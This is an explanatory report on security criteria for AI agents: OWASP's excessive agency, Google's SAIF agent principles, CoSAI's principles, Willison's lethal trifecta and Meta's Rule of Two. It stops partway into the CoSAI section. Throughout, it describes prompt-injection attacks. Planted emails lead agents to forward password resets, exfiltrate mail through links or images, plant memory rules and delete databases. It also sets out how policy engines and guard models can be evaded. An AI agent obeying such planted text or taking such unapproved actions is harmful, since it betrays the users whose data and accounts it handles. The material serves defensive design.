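# OWASP's excessive agency, Google's SAIF and CoSAI's principles as tests of when an AI assistant feature changes risk

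## Background: agents, prompt injection and the bodies that wrote the criteria

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through other software. An older assistant might suggest wording for an email, while an agent can find the email, write the reply and send it. The best-known tests for judging when an agent's powers become dangerous come from OWASP, a software security foundation; Google; the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group; the programmer Simon Willison; and Meta. These tests are meant for people who build and run agents, but they might also help decide whether a new feature in an existing assistant adds enough risk to need new protections or a public account of the danger.

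### How an assistant becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a mailbox by itself. To make that possible, a developer writes functions such as "search mail" or "fetch web page", describes them in the model's input, and adds ordinary software that runs whichever function the model's output names. Each of these functions is called a tool. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* uses the word "extension", and some vendors say "skill" or "plugin".

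When a user asks what the landlord wanted, the software sends the model that question along with the list of tools. The model responds with a call to the mail search that includes the landlord's name. The software runs the search, appends the results to the text and calls the model again. This time the model may pick a tool that opens one of the messages. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software halts it. After a few rounds, the user's one-line question is a small part of the text that steers the next step, and most of the rest comes from the mailbox.

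OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, shows what is new about agents by comparing one with an employee and a conventional program. Each is processing invoices and finds a subscription that needs renewing. The employee recognises a new commitment and asks someone. The program stops, because its rules do not cover renewals. The agent may infer that renewing helps to keep the invoices moving, and try to pay. This can happen without an attack, because the agent has access to the payment system and incomplete instructions.

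How much an agent can do depends on its permissions and autonomy as well as its tools. A permission is what another system lets a tool do once the tool has logged in. A tool can have more permissions than it needs. In OWASP's example, a tool meant only to read a database connects with an account that can also insert, change and delete records. Autonomy is how far the agent may go before a person has to decide something. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and graded autonomy by the role left to the user, from operator at level 1, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer at level 5. Within a single product, ordinary chat may be at level 1 while a "deep research" mode runs at levels 3 to 5.

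Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that a program gets only the access its job requires. Guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts describes agents that break this rule, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

### Prompt injection and exfiltration

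A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email as a single sequence of text. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the central security problem of agents to this fact. Models cannot reliably tell which instructions carry authority, so they will often follow any that reach them. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in material the model will read, and the model may act on them, an attack Willison named prompt injection.

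His example is an email addressed to "Simon's assistant". The sender claims that Simon wants his password-reset emails forwarded to the sender's address and then deleted from the inbox. If Simon asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent reads this message with the rest. If it has tools for forwarding and deleting email, it may forward and delete the reset emails. The attacker can then use the reset links to take over Simon's accounts, and Simon may see only the summary.

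Security researchers call this kind of theft exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who should not have it. Email is the obvious channel, but Willison points out that any tool that requests a web address can also send data out, because the stolen text can form part of the address and the attacker's server records the addresses requested from it. Data can leak the same way when an image loads or the user clicks a link.

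People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its developer forbids. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Willison thinks the confusion does practical harm because developers who treat the two as the same problem dismiss both as just an embarrassment for the model's vendor.

No known defence stops every attempt, and an attacker whose message fails can always reword it. Willison scorned filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, calling that a failing grade in web security. More than a year later, OWASP tells designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). That assumption is why the tests concentrate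 on an agent's powers and put so little weight on the model's good behaviour.

### Why a feature can change the risk when the model stays the same

If an assistant can only read and summarise mail, a hostile message can spoil the summary and perhaps mislead the reader, but it cannot get anything forwarded, provided the app does not load images or links that the model writes into the summary. If the company then adds a tool for sending mail without changing the model, the model is about as likely as before to follow the message's instructions, but the consequences are much worse.

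OpenAI uses "reachable surface" for the data, systems, actions and destinations available to an agent. It uses "effective blast radius" for the harm still possible when the controls are working, and "maximum completed effect" for the worst outcome the agent can bring about before somebody else has to make a decision. Adding a send tool enlarges the reachable surface and, unless the company adds controls, the other two as well. Some launches don't change the reachable surface. Removing a confirmation click, for example, gives the agent no new tools or permissions but lets it complete actions it could previously only propose.

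A feature that only retrieves information can also change risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that web search can insert outside text into the model's input, allowing prompt injection. It says every component added to an agent expands the attack surface.

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, which reports how they tested it and what risks they found. The card may include figures on how often the model obeys planted instructions. These figures are useful but incomplete, because the damage an obedient model can do depends on the product around it, and that product may not have existed during testing. Staufer and colleagues argue that the behaviour that matters most for safety comes from planning, tools, memory and policies, and not from the model's capabilities alone. At the end of 2025, only four of the 30 agents they examined had their own system card: ChatGPT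 Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the 30, they found no published results from the developer's internal safety tests.

Users can add to the difficulty by connecting tools in combinations that the developer never tried. Twenty of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect outside tools to an agent. Willison observed that vendors usually fixed injection flaws in their own products quickly, mostly by closing the outbound channel. They cannot do this when the user has assembled the tools.

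### The authors and their standing

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known for ranked "Top 10" lists of software risks. Its GenAI Security Project began in May 2023 with a list for applications built on language models, and OWASP states that expert volunteers do all the research. The project's test is whether an agent has more functionality, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP calls this "excessive agency" and moved it from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. OWASP (2026) reports more than 30,000 project members, based on a count of members on LinkedIn, and names several security vendors as sponsors.

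Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 and describes it as conceptual. Its six elements mostly concern how an organisation runs its security, for instance by automating defences and extending threat detection to AI. The principles for agents come from a later paper, *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025), which calls for human control, limited powers and observable actions.

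CoSAI started in July 2024 as a project of OASIS Open, a non-profit standards body. CoSAI's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI, an OASIS Open Project* (2024) lists Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as its main founding sponsors, with Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among the others. By February 2026 it had more than 40 partner organisations, and Meta had joined the top tier of sponsors, according to OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026). CoSAI's three principles for agents, published in July 2025, cover much the same topics as Google's.

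Simon Willison, the programmer who created the data tool Datasette, has collected dozens of exfiltration attacks on his blog. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" to warn against any agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He does not speak for a standards body, and his test is respected because it is simple and supported by the many cases he has collected.

Meta, which owns Facebook, develops AI models and agents. Its *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that an agent working without supervision should be able to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or data, and change things or communicate externally. It credits Willison's trifecta and a similarly named policy from Chromium, the open-source browser project.

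These five opinions are not independent. Google had spent a year assembling CoSAI before the launch, according to Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, and it later gave the coalition SAIF's data, including a map of AI security risks. Meta borrowed from Willison and then joined CoSAI. OWASP now has a place on the coalition's Technical Steering Committee (CoSAI, 2026). So when two of the tests agree, it may only be because one group had read the other's work. Several of CoSAI's sponsors also sell the agents that its principles would cover.

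This contact has not produced a common standard. In May 2026 OWASP's project, CoSAI, the US standards agency NIST and others formed a group called MOSAIC to align their advice. Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) says they did so because organisations faced a confusing mix of recommendations that often conflicted.

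### What a feature-risk criterion would have to do

A feature-risk criterion is a rule a reviewer can use before launch to decide whether a planned feature calls for new safeguards or published safety information. The reviewer would have to compare the product with and without the feature, since the assistant may already be dangerous and the feature may make no difference. The rule would have to rely on facts available at the design stage, which in practice are the tools, the permissions, the sources of text and the points where a person must give approval. Two reviewers with the same facts should reach the same answer.

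The test must also classify some features as not changing risk. The Australian centre's remark that every component widens the attack surface is a sound warning, but as a launch rule it would flag every new connector and search box, and a company would soon ignore it.

How to safeguard a feature and what to publish about it are separate decisions. A company might give its assistant a tool for sending messages, require the user to confirm each one, and bring the risk back to roughly where it was. It would still have to decide whether to tell users and outside researchers about the tool and its remaining weaknesses.

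The published texts deal almost entirely with safeguards. OWASP (2026) names developers, architects, security teams and their chiefs as the readers of its current list. CoSAI (2025) addresses agent developers, adopters and security engineers, and the transparency it recommends is largely logs and monitoring for the people who operate the system. Meta offers its rule to developers as a supplement to least privilege, and Díaz and Olive call Google's framework "aspirational". These texts are security guidance, which a company can follow or ignore, rather than disclosure rules. Anyone who wants to use their tests to decide what a developer must publish has to make and defend the case for doing so.

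## OWASP's test: more functionality, permissions or autonomy than the task needs

OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets an AI system take damaging actions when its model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in an email or compromised another agent that passes work to the system. The model may also have misread a badly written prompt or hallucinated, presenting invented information as fact.

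This breadth helps anyone reviewing a feature before launch. If an assistant can delete files without asking, its user can lose them through an attack or an ordinary misunderstanding, and the same fix addresses both. The reviewer does not first have to estimate how often the model will go wrong.

### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP traces the vulnerability to one or more of three root causes. One is excessive functionality, which means that the agent's tools can do things its job does not require. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer wants an agent to read documents in a repository but chooses a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. In another, a developer replaces a trial plugin with a better one but leaves the old one where the agent can still call it. OWASP also describes a tool meant to run one specific shell command (a typed instruction to the operating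 system) that fails to block others. A reviewer could spot the delete function or the leftover plugin by reading the list of tools. The shell tool's flaw is harder to spot because its description may mention only the intended command.

A tool has excessive permissions when the account it uses on another system allows more than the task needs. One of OWASP's examples is a tool that only needs to read a database but logs in with the right to change and delete records. The other is a tool for reading the current user's documents that connects through a privileged account with access to everyone's files. The second tool only reads, as it should, but a junior employee might use it to read the director's papers.

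OWASP's example of excessive autonomy is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm. The task may require the delete function, and the tool may be using the right account, but the design is at fault because nobody checks a high-impact action before it happens.

Autonomy is the least traditional part of the test. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternate term for running software with more privilege than it needs. Its note on the term mentions functionality and permissions but not autonomy. The omission is understandable, since the principle of least privilege already covered what a program could reach, and conventional programs had little freedom to choose their next step.

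### The mailbox example

OWASP illustrates this with a personal assistant that summarises incoming email. The assistant needs to read messages, but the developer chose a plugin that can also send them. An attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions. The model follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding what it finds to the attacker.

The theft requires a function for sending mail, an account that permits sending, and the freedom to send without the user. OWASP offers a separate fix for each:

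- The developer can replace the plugin with one that only reads mail. The model may still obey the attacker and try to send a message, but the software around it has no sending function to run.
- The developer can keep the plugin and connect it to the mailbox with read-only access. OAuth, a common standard for granting an app limited access to an account, makes this possible. The plugin can now ask the mail service to send a message, and the service will refuse.
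- The developer can keep both the plugin and the wider access, but make the user review every draft and press "send". The theft fails if the user notices a strange message addressed to a stranger.

Read-only access works even if the developer never noticed that the plugin could send mail, and it still works if an update adds new functions to the plugin. Manual review is weaker because it depends on the user's attention, and the evidence on how well people review such requests is mixed. But it is the only fix that still lets the assistant help send mail. For a product that only summarises mail, the other two fixes remove nothing the user needs.

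None of them prevents every leak from the mailbox, because an app that loads images in the summary can still leak data through the images' addresses. OWASP covers this under another entry on its list, improper output handling, which concerns software that fails to check a model's output. In the 2026 edition, that entry explicitly includes apps that fetch outside resources mentioned in the output, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide to the changes. A reviewer who checked only for excessive agency could therefore approve a read-only summariser that still leaks mail.

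### What OWASP tells developers to do

The 2025 entry has eight preventive measures, several of which reverse the causes. OWASP tells developers to give the agent as few tools as possible and to keep each tool's functions to a minimum. If an application doesn't need to fetch web pages, its agent should not have a tool for fetching them. OWASP also tells developers to avoid open-ended tools. An agent that has to write its results to a file could use a general shell tool, but then it could also run any other command. With a tool that can only write files, it could do much less damage.

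OWASP illustrates excessive permissions with an agent that recommends products to customers. The agent might need to read the "products" table in a database, but it does not need to see other tables or change any records. OWASP wants the database to enforce these limits through the account the tool uses, because telling the model to leave the other tables alone would not be enough. Tools should also act with the rights of the particular user, so an agent reading someone's code should log in as that person with the narrowest access that works.

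OWASP also wants the approval step to sit outside the model. In an app that writes and publishes social media posts, that means putting it in the tool that publishes them or the system that receives them. If the developer only instructs the model to ask first, the model may not follow that instruction when a hostile message contradicts it.

Complete mediation is the security principle that a system checks every access request against its rules. If an agent asks a document store to delete a file, the store should check whether the user may delete it, even if the model has already decided that the deletion is fine. OWASP assigns this decision to the store because the store can apply fixed rules, whereas an attacker can persuade a model to allow the deletion. In September 2026 OWASP announced the donation of the Agent Control Standard to it, which it says will extend its guidance towards enforcement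 while an agent is running.

However, complete mediation blocks only what the rules forbid. In the mailbox example, the user is allowed to forward their own mail, so a mail service that checked only the user's rights would allow the theft. The service would need a narrower rule for the agent than for the user, such as read-only access.

The eighth measure is ordinary secure coding, including cleaning up the model's inputs and outputs and testing the software for flaws. OWASP then lists two steps that it says will not prevent excessive agency but can limit the damage. The first is logging and monitoring what the tools and connected systems do. The second is rate limiting, which caps the number of actions in a given period and gives monitors more time to notice trouble. This distinction is useful in a feature review because keeping logs does not resolve a finding of excessive agency.

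### From eighth place to third

Excessive agency was number eight on OWASP's first list, in 2023. That entry, *LLM08*, already had the three causes and nearly all the same cases, although it called the tools "plugins". It also included the warning that logs and rate limits only reduce damage, as a copy on a documentation site shows.

In the 2025 edition, the entry moved to sixth place and OWASP added compromised peer agents to the possible triggers. OWASP also relaxed its advice on human approval, from having a person approve all actions to requiring approval for high-impact ones. This is more practical for an agent that takes dozens of steps, but someone now has to decide which actions are high-impact.

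The mailbox example also changed, from an attacker using the victim's account to send spam in the 2023 version to an attacker stealing the victim's mail in 2025. OWASP kept the suggestion that a rate limit on sending would reduce the harm. That makes sense for spam, which depends on volume, but it helps much less against theft, since a single email can carry a password-reset link.

OWASP published the current edition, which ranks excessive agency third, in August 2026. The ranking drew on incident records for the first time, alongside the usual vote of practitioners. The test hardly changed. Infosecurity Magazine gives the same definition and the same three causes, with advice to minimise tools, their functions and their permissions. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a comparison of the editions by the security testing firm Citadelo, found that the recommended measures "did not change much",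 although the document grew from 46 pages to 122.

The main addition is that the excessive agency entry now refers readers to another OWASP list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for models that are actors, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. Invicti explains that the project now distinguishes these from models that serve as a component of an application. OWASP also moved the references to outside security frameworks from the individual entries into one appendix. A product that failed the 2025 test would very probably fail the 2026 one for the same reasons, so the higher rank signals greater urgency more than a change in what companies should look for.

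### Least agency

OWASP released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who helped lead the work on the list, wrote in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already discussed excessive agency, but its members felt they had to go deeper into the security of agents.

The new list came with the principle of least agency, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes as giving agents only the minimum autonomy required for safe, bounded tasks. The older entry's example of excessive autonomy was deleting something without asking for confirmation. Least agency is broader because it applies to every choice a developer leaves to the model. For instance, if a monthly report always uses the same four spreadsheets, a developer can write a program that opens them and leave only the writing to the model.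 An agent free to search the whole drive would have more autonomy than the report requires, even if it could not delete anything.

The agentic list also splits up matters that the older entry had treated together:

- **Agent goal hijack (ASI01)** occurs when malicious content changes the agent's objective or its path to a decision. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden prompts made a workplace assistant leak data.
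- **Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02)** covers agents that use legitimate tools harmfully, because of an ambiguous prompt, too much privilege or poisoned input. Their example is Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant.
- **Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03)** concerns credentials. An agent may reuse, extend or leak access that it inherited from a person or another system.

The mailbox theft could fall under all of these. The hostile email changes the agent's goal, and the agent then misuses the sending tool. If the plugin logged in through a shared account, the attacker might reach other people's mail too. Dividing the attack this way helps a security team assign work, since different people may look after the model's inputs, the tools and the accounts.

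The older test can also miss tool misuse, because an agent can misuse a tool that it needs. An assistant whose job is to answer customers has to send messages, so a reviewer looking for surplus functions would find nothing wrong with the sending tool, even though an attacker could still use it.

### Scoring an agent's traits

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores some of this numerically. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. AIVSS starts from CVSS, the security industry's usual 0-to-10 scale for rating software flaws, and adds points for the traits of the agent that contains the flaw.

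An assessor gives each of ten traits a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows what earns a full point and how OWASP scores one of its worked examples, in which an agent has kept administrator credentials from an earlier session and uses them for privileged actions without further checks.

| Trait | What earns a full point | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 1.0 |
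| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 1.0 |
| Language | Plans and uses tools directly from ordinary-language prompts | 1.0 |
| Context | Makes decisions from broad signals in its surroundings | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | Varies greatly in behaviour, with weak safeguards | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Leaves people unable to trace why it acted | 1.0 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory across sessions | 1.0 |
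| Identity | Can take on different roles while running | 1.0 |
| Multi-agent | Coordinates with other agents in complex ways | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Can change its own tools or control flow, or generate and run code | 0.0 |

The traits add up to 8. The assessor then works out the uplift, which is the part of the score due to the agent:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (trait total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

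The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the danger is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default, partly because an attacker can often reuse a published prompt injection with little effort. The flaw in the example has a CVSS score of 8.7, which is 1.3 below the maximum of 10, so the uplift is 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 1.0. Adding the uplift to the CVSS score gives 9.7, which falls in the "critical" band.

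Finally, the assessor multiplies the total by a mitigation factor. This is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the company has tested. Strong protections would lower the example's score to 6.5, or "medium". OWASP set the 0.67 floor by consensus, without measuring how well protections work, and calls it provisional. It also warns against averaging scores or reading much into small differences within a band.

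The formula changes the score most when the underlying flaw is minor. OWASP mentions a flaw whose CVSS score rises from 2.1 to 7.1 because of the agent around it, which implies a trait total of about 6.5. In such a case, OWASP advises constraining the agent, for example by restricting its tools or shortening its memory, because patching the flaw alone would not materially reduce the risk. Cutting the trait total to 3 would lower the score from 7.1 to 4.4.

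As a test for new features, however, the scoring system has drawbacks. It scores vulnerabilities, so a reviewer must find a flaw before using it. It also gives every trait the same weight. Adding a tightly restricted sending tool to a read-only assistant would raise the "tools" trait from 0 to 0.5. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5, that adds only about a quarter of a point, although the tool may let an attacker steal data rather than just spoil a summary. The assessor would have to capture that difference by raising the CVSS score itself, which does account for harm to other systems. Finally, the traits measure how much agency the assistant has, not whether it has more than its task needs, which is what OWASP means by "excessive".

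### The case for the test

The main strength of OWASP's original test is that each problem a reviewer finds comes with a specific repair. The developer can remove an unnecessary delete function, narrow the access of an account that can open too many files, or add a confirmation step before a dangerous action that happens without review.

Google has turned the test into advice for phone app developers. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* tells them to limit the tools and Android permissions available to the model, check that each tool has a minimal and specific function, and require human approval for high-impact operations. Developers can check an app against those instructions without special knowledge of language models.

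The repairs also keep working after an attack on the model succeeds, as Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told the security firm ReversingLabs. He argued that a model's behaviour is probabilistic but the permissions around it can be deterministic. If a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database, the company has a small problem rather than a possible breach.

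Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he doubted excessive agency deserved its high rank. An agent produces new behaviour each time it runs, he said, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. He also thinks restricting agents will make them less able to find and close their own security gaps, and he would put more effort into detecting failures quickly and helping the system adapt. Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that monitor agents continuously, similarly argues in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* that fixed policies are insufficient when agents choose and combine tools as they go.

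A read-only login stops an agent from sending mail, whether the model tried to because of an attack, a misunderstanding or something nobody had thought of. It therefore works even though Maccherone is right that a reviewer cannot foresee everything an agent will do. His objection is stronger against long chains of approval steps, where a person has to judge each new action. It also points to a real drawback of limiting permissions, since an agent that isn't allowed to change a system cannot repair it.

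### The missing baseline

A reviewer can judge an agent's powers excessive only by comparing them with its task. Nearly all of OWASP's examples start with a narrow task, such as a mailbox assistant that summarises email or a shopping agent that recommends products. This makes it easy to see that the agent doesn't need the power to send mail or delete records.

A general assistant has no single task to compare its tools with. Its user may want a summary of the morning's mail, then a reply to the landlord, then a flight, so almost any tool is necessary for something the user might ask. If a company describes its product as an assistant that can help with anything, no tool can exceed what the product needs. Two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool for sending email because one thinks of the product as a mail reader and the other as a secretary.

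Launching a feature makes this worse, because the launch changes the task. Suppose a company adds sending to its mail summariser and announces that the assistant can now answer email. The sending function would be excessive for summarising mail, but it is no longer excessive once the task includes answering it. A hostile email would work equally well however the company described the task. The test is good at catching capabilities included by accident, such as a delete function that came with the same plugin. It is much weaker on capabilities the company added deliberately, which are usually the ones it announces.

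Some of OWASP's advice still applies when the task is not narrow. The social media app needs its publishing function because it exists to publish posts, but OWASP still recommends that the user approve posts before they go out. Similarly, an assistant working for one person should not use an account with access to everyone's files, however broad its job.

Least agency suggests a further answer, because it refers to bounded tasks. A developer could treat each request to a general assistant as its own task, with its own baseline. When the user asked for a summary, the software would offer the model only the tools for reading mail. It would add the sending tool when the user asked for a reply. The software would have to choose the tools based on the user's request before the model read any messages, because a hostile email could otherwise lead the model to treat sending as part of the task.

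This approach would still fail for some requests. If the user says "answer anything urgent in my inbox", the assistant must read mail from strangers and send its own replies. The task needs both functions and their permissions, so only autonomy can be restricted. OWASP's 2025 entry calls for approval of high-impact actions but gives only a few examples. Citadelo offers a fuller list: sending, deleting, paying, deploying code and changing permissions. If a company adopted a list like that before designing the feature, two reviewers could agree that the assistant needed a confirmation step even if they disagreed about what the assistant was for.

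## Google's and CoSAI's test: human control, limited powers and observable actions

OWASP's test compares an agent's powers with its task, but a general assistant has no fixed task. In May 2025, Díaz, Olive and their Google colleague Christoph Kern suggested getting around this by letting an agent's permissions change with each request. Their suggestion was part of a set of three principles: agents need identifiable human controllers, limited powers, and actions that people can observe. CoSAI published three similar principles two months later, but it was warier of relying on users to approve what their agents do.

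### Rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure

Google built its principles around two risks. One is rogue actions, where an agent does something unintended, harmful or against policy. Prompt injection is a key cause, but Díaz and Olive also describe cases without an attacker. An agent told to "email Mike about the project update" might pick the wrong Mike and send him confidential information. An agent might also misread a button on a complicated website and buy something by accident.

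Sensitive data disclosure means private information reaches the wrong person, often through exfiltration. Díaz and Olive mention web addresses and images as channels for this, along with the notes programmers attach to code changes, where an attacker can trick an agent into hiding secrets.

OWASP covers leaks through images, but not in its entry on excessive agency. Google's paper treats displaying the answer as one stage of an agent's work, along with taking in text, planning, using tools and keeping memories. It gives developers questions to ask about each stage. A reviewer who followed the paper would therefore check how a mail summariser displays images, even if the summariser had no tool for sending anything.

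The stage-by-stage approach also draws attention to memory. If an agent summarises a malicious document and stores part of it as a "fact", the planted text can influence unrelated tasks later. Google's *Focus on Agents*, an extension of SAIF, describes a rule hidden in a calendar invitation that makes the agent open the front door when the user later says an unrelated keyword. Adding memory means one hostile document can affect many later conversations, even though the assistant gains no new power over doors or mailboxes.

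### What the three principles demand

Under the principle of human control, every agent must have a known set of controlling users, and the system must reliably tell their instructions apart from everything else the agent reads. The user must also confirm critical or irreversible actions. Díaz and Olive's examples are deleting large amounts of data, authorising a significant payment and changing security settings.

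When a team shares an agent, the system also has to identify which member is speaking and apply that person's permissions. Otherwise one member could read another's files or trigger an action that affects a colleague. A company that opens a personal assistant to whole teams would have to build these controls even if it added no tools.

The principle of limited powers starts from least privilege, so an agent built for research should not be able to modify financial accounts. A general-purpose agent may need many permissions over a week, so Google wants software to restrict it while it runs, leaving active only the permissions relevant to each request. For example, the agent should not be able to delete files while helping a user with a short story.

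Google later described least privilege as the "upper bound" on an agent's permissions. Ordinary least privilege would let a mail assistant keep every permission its user sometimes needs, whereas Google's principle sets a new baseline for each request, much as least agency suggests. Adding a feature that answers email would therefore not justify keeping the sending tool active while the assistant writes a summary.

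The same idea applies to data. An agent that fills in forms should share only information appropriate to the form, and Google suggests a reference monitor, software that checks each access, to hold back the rest. One reason is that attackers can confuse an agent about its situation, for instance by getting it to reveal a user's health history while booking a restaurant. Díaz and Olive add that agents must not be able to raise their own permissions beyond what someone has authorised in advance, and that users must be able to inspect and revoke any authority they have given.

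Observability requires a log of the agent's inputs, its tool calls and their parameters, and its outputs. Where feasible, the log should also include the agent's planning. The parameters are important because a record of "send email" without the recipient's address doesn't show whether the email went to the wrong person. The logs contain private data, so the developer has to protect them.

Google also asks developers to label each action an agent can take, recording whether it changes something or only reads, and whether it handles sensitive data. Users should be able to see which sources the agent consulted and what it intends to do, especially before a risky step. OWASP counts logging as a way to limit damage, not prevent it, but the labels can help prevent it because other software can check them before the agent acts.

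### How the policy engine decides

Google calls the software that does this checking a policy engine. It runs outside the model and applies fixed rules to each action the model proposes. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a desk chair, and the agent finds one for $340:

1. The model produces a call to the purchasing tool, with the chair and its price as parameters.
2. The policy engine intercepts the call before the tool runs.
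3. The engine checks the risk of the action, such as whether it spends money and whether anyone can reverse it. It can also take account of the current context and the agent's earlier actions, including whether the agent recently read untrusted data.
4. The engine applies its rules and then allows the purchase, blocks it or asks the user to confirm.

In Díaz and Olive's example rule, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. The $340 chair would therefore need the user's approval, while a $60 lamp would presumably go through without it. The engine would block a $700 desk even if the shop's web page had persuaded the model to buy it, because the engine only compares the price with the limit.

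As stated, this rule would let a manipulated agent make six purchases of $90 each without asking anyone. A developer who copied it would also need a rule for total spending, which the engine could apply if it kept a record of earlier purchases.

In the second example, if the agent has just processed data from a known suspicious source, the engine stops it from sending external email unless the user explicitly approves. In OWASP's mailbox example, this would prevent the theft only if the company already knew the attacker's address was suspicious, and an attacker can easily open a new account. A developer could instead treat all outside mail as untrusted, which would give the user a chance to stop the theft but also require them to approve every reply to the landlord.

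In *How Google secures AI Agents*, Chuvakin (2025) explains that the engine gets information about each action from an "action manifest", which describes the action's effects, the types of data involved and the authentication it needs. In his example, a user asks an agent to set up a virtual machine, but a prompt injection makes the agent try to delete all the company's databases. The engine identifies the deletion from its manifest and blocks it. This works even if the engine doesn't recognise the injection, provided that someone has described the deletion correctly in the manifest.

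Because the rules are fixed, developers can test them and auditors can inspect them. But Díaz and Olive concede that writing rules for a huge range of actions is complex and hard to scale. Rules also lack context. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be sharing a summary at the user's request or leaking the document to an attacker. The sequence is the same in both cases, so a simple rule has to allow both or block both.

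### Using models as a second layer

Google's second layer uses AI models to make judgements that fixed rules cannot. During training, developers can show a model many prompt injections and teach it to ignore or flag them. They can also mark which parts of the input came from the user. Smaller "guard models" can look for signs of an attack, such as a passage in an email that reads like an instruction. Another model can examine the agent's plan and estimate how likely the plan is to lead to a bad outcome.

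These methods may catch attacks that rule writers did not foresee, and they make attacks harder. But Díaz and Olive acknowledge that new attacks can still get past the models and that the models may fail unpredictably. They say these defences are not enough on their own for critical or irreversible actions. Google tests both layers by repeating old attacks after a fix, trying variations on them, and having people attack the system as an outsider would.

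A developer also has to decide what the second layer may change. In Google's example, a worrying risk estimate for a plan can trigger stricter rules or a review. An attacker who fools a model that can only add restrictions still has to get past the policy engine. But if the model can also waive a confirmation because a plan seems safe, fooling it may be enough to complete the action.

### Willison's review

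Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, liked the principle of observability and the policy engine. AI systems that hid what they were doing already frustrated him, and the paper convinced him that there was also a strong security argument against hiding it, because users who see less are less likely to notice that a prompt injection has taken over.

He liked the policy engine because it would not require users to confirm every action. Users who have to do that soon click "yes" without reading, he argued, so it is better to require confirmation only when an action is irreversible or costs more than a certain amount. He also approved of the rule about external email because it takes into account whether an attacker's text may have influenced the action.

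Willison was much less convinced that permissions could follow the user's task. He could only imagine building this by adding another AI system to work out the task and adjust the permissions, and a hostile email might manipulate that system too. He also had trouble seeing why the second layer as a whole was worth adding, since its defences offered no guarantees.

His sharpest criticism was about the questions Google gives developers, one of which is whether an agent can clearly distinguish trusted user input from untrusted input. Willison replied that no unambiguous separation is possible, and that the wording implies "a solution that does not exist". He noted that Google's paper itself soon states that current models do not rigorously separate the parts of their input. He preferred the firmer position of another recent paper, on design patterns for agents. Its rule was that once an agent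 has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

This is a serious problem for anyone using the principles as a test, because the principle of human control requires the same separation. If the principle is taken literally, every agent that reads outside text fails it, with or without the new feature, so it cannot help a reviewer decide about the feature. But developers can meet a weaker version. The software around the model can record which text the user typed and which came from a tool, even though the model may follow instructions in either. A policy engine can use that record to decide whether to allow an email.

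Setting permissions before the model reads any mail also partly answers the doubt about them. Google now recommends something similar: permissions that adapt to the user's query and to "trusted contextual information". This approach fails when a user says "do whatever the landlord's email asks", because only the email shows which permissions the task needs.

CoSAI has since come close to Willison's position. Its *The Future of Agentic Security* (2026) calls judging intent reliably from ordinary language an unsolved problem, and says experts currently consider it theoretically impossible to prove that a model will never follow an injected instruction. The industry's own security guidance therefore no longer treats these problems as details for developers to sort out.

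### What CoSAI's principles add

Under CoSAI's principles (2025), agentic systems should be human-governed and accountable, bounded and resilient, and transparent and verifiable. "Human-governed", "bounded" and "transparent" roughly match Google's three principles, and most of what CoSAI adds comes under "accountable", "resilient" and "verifiable".

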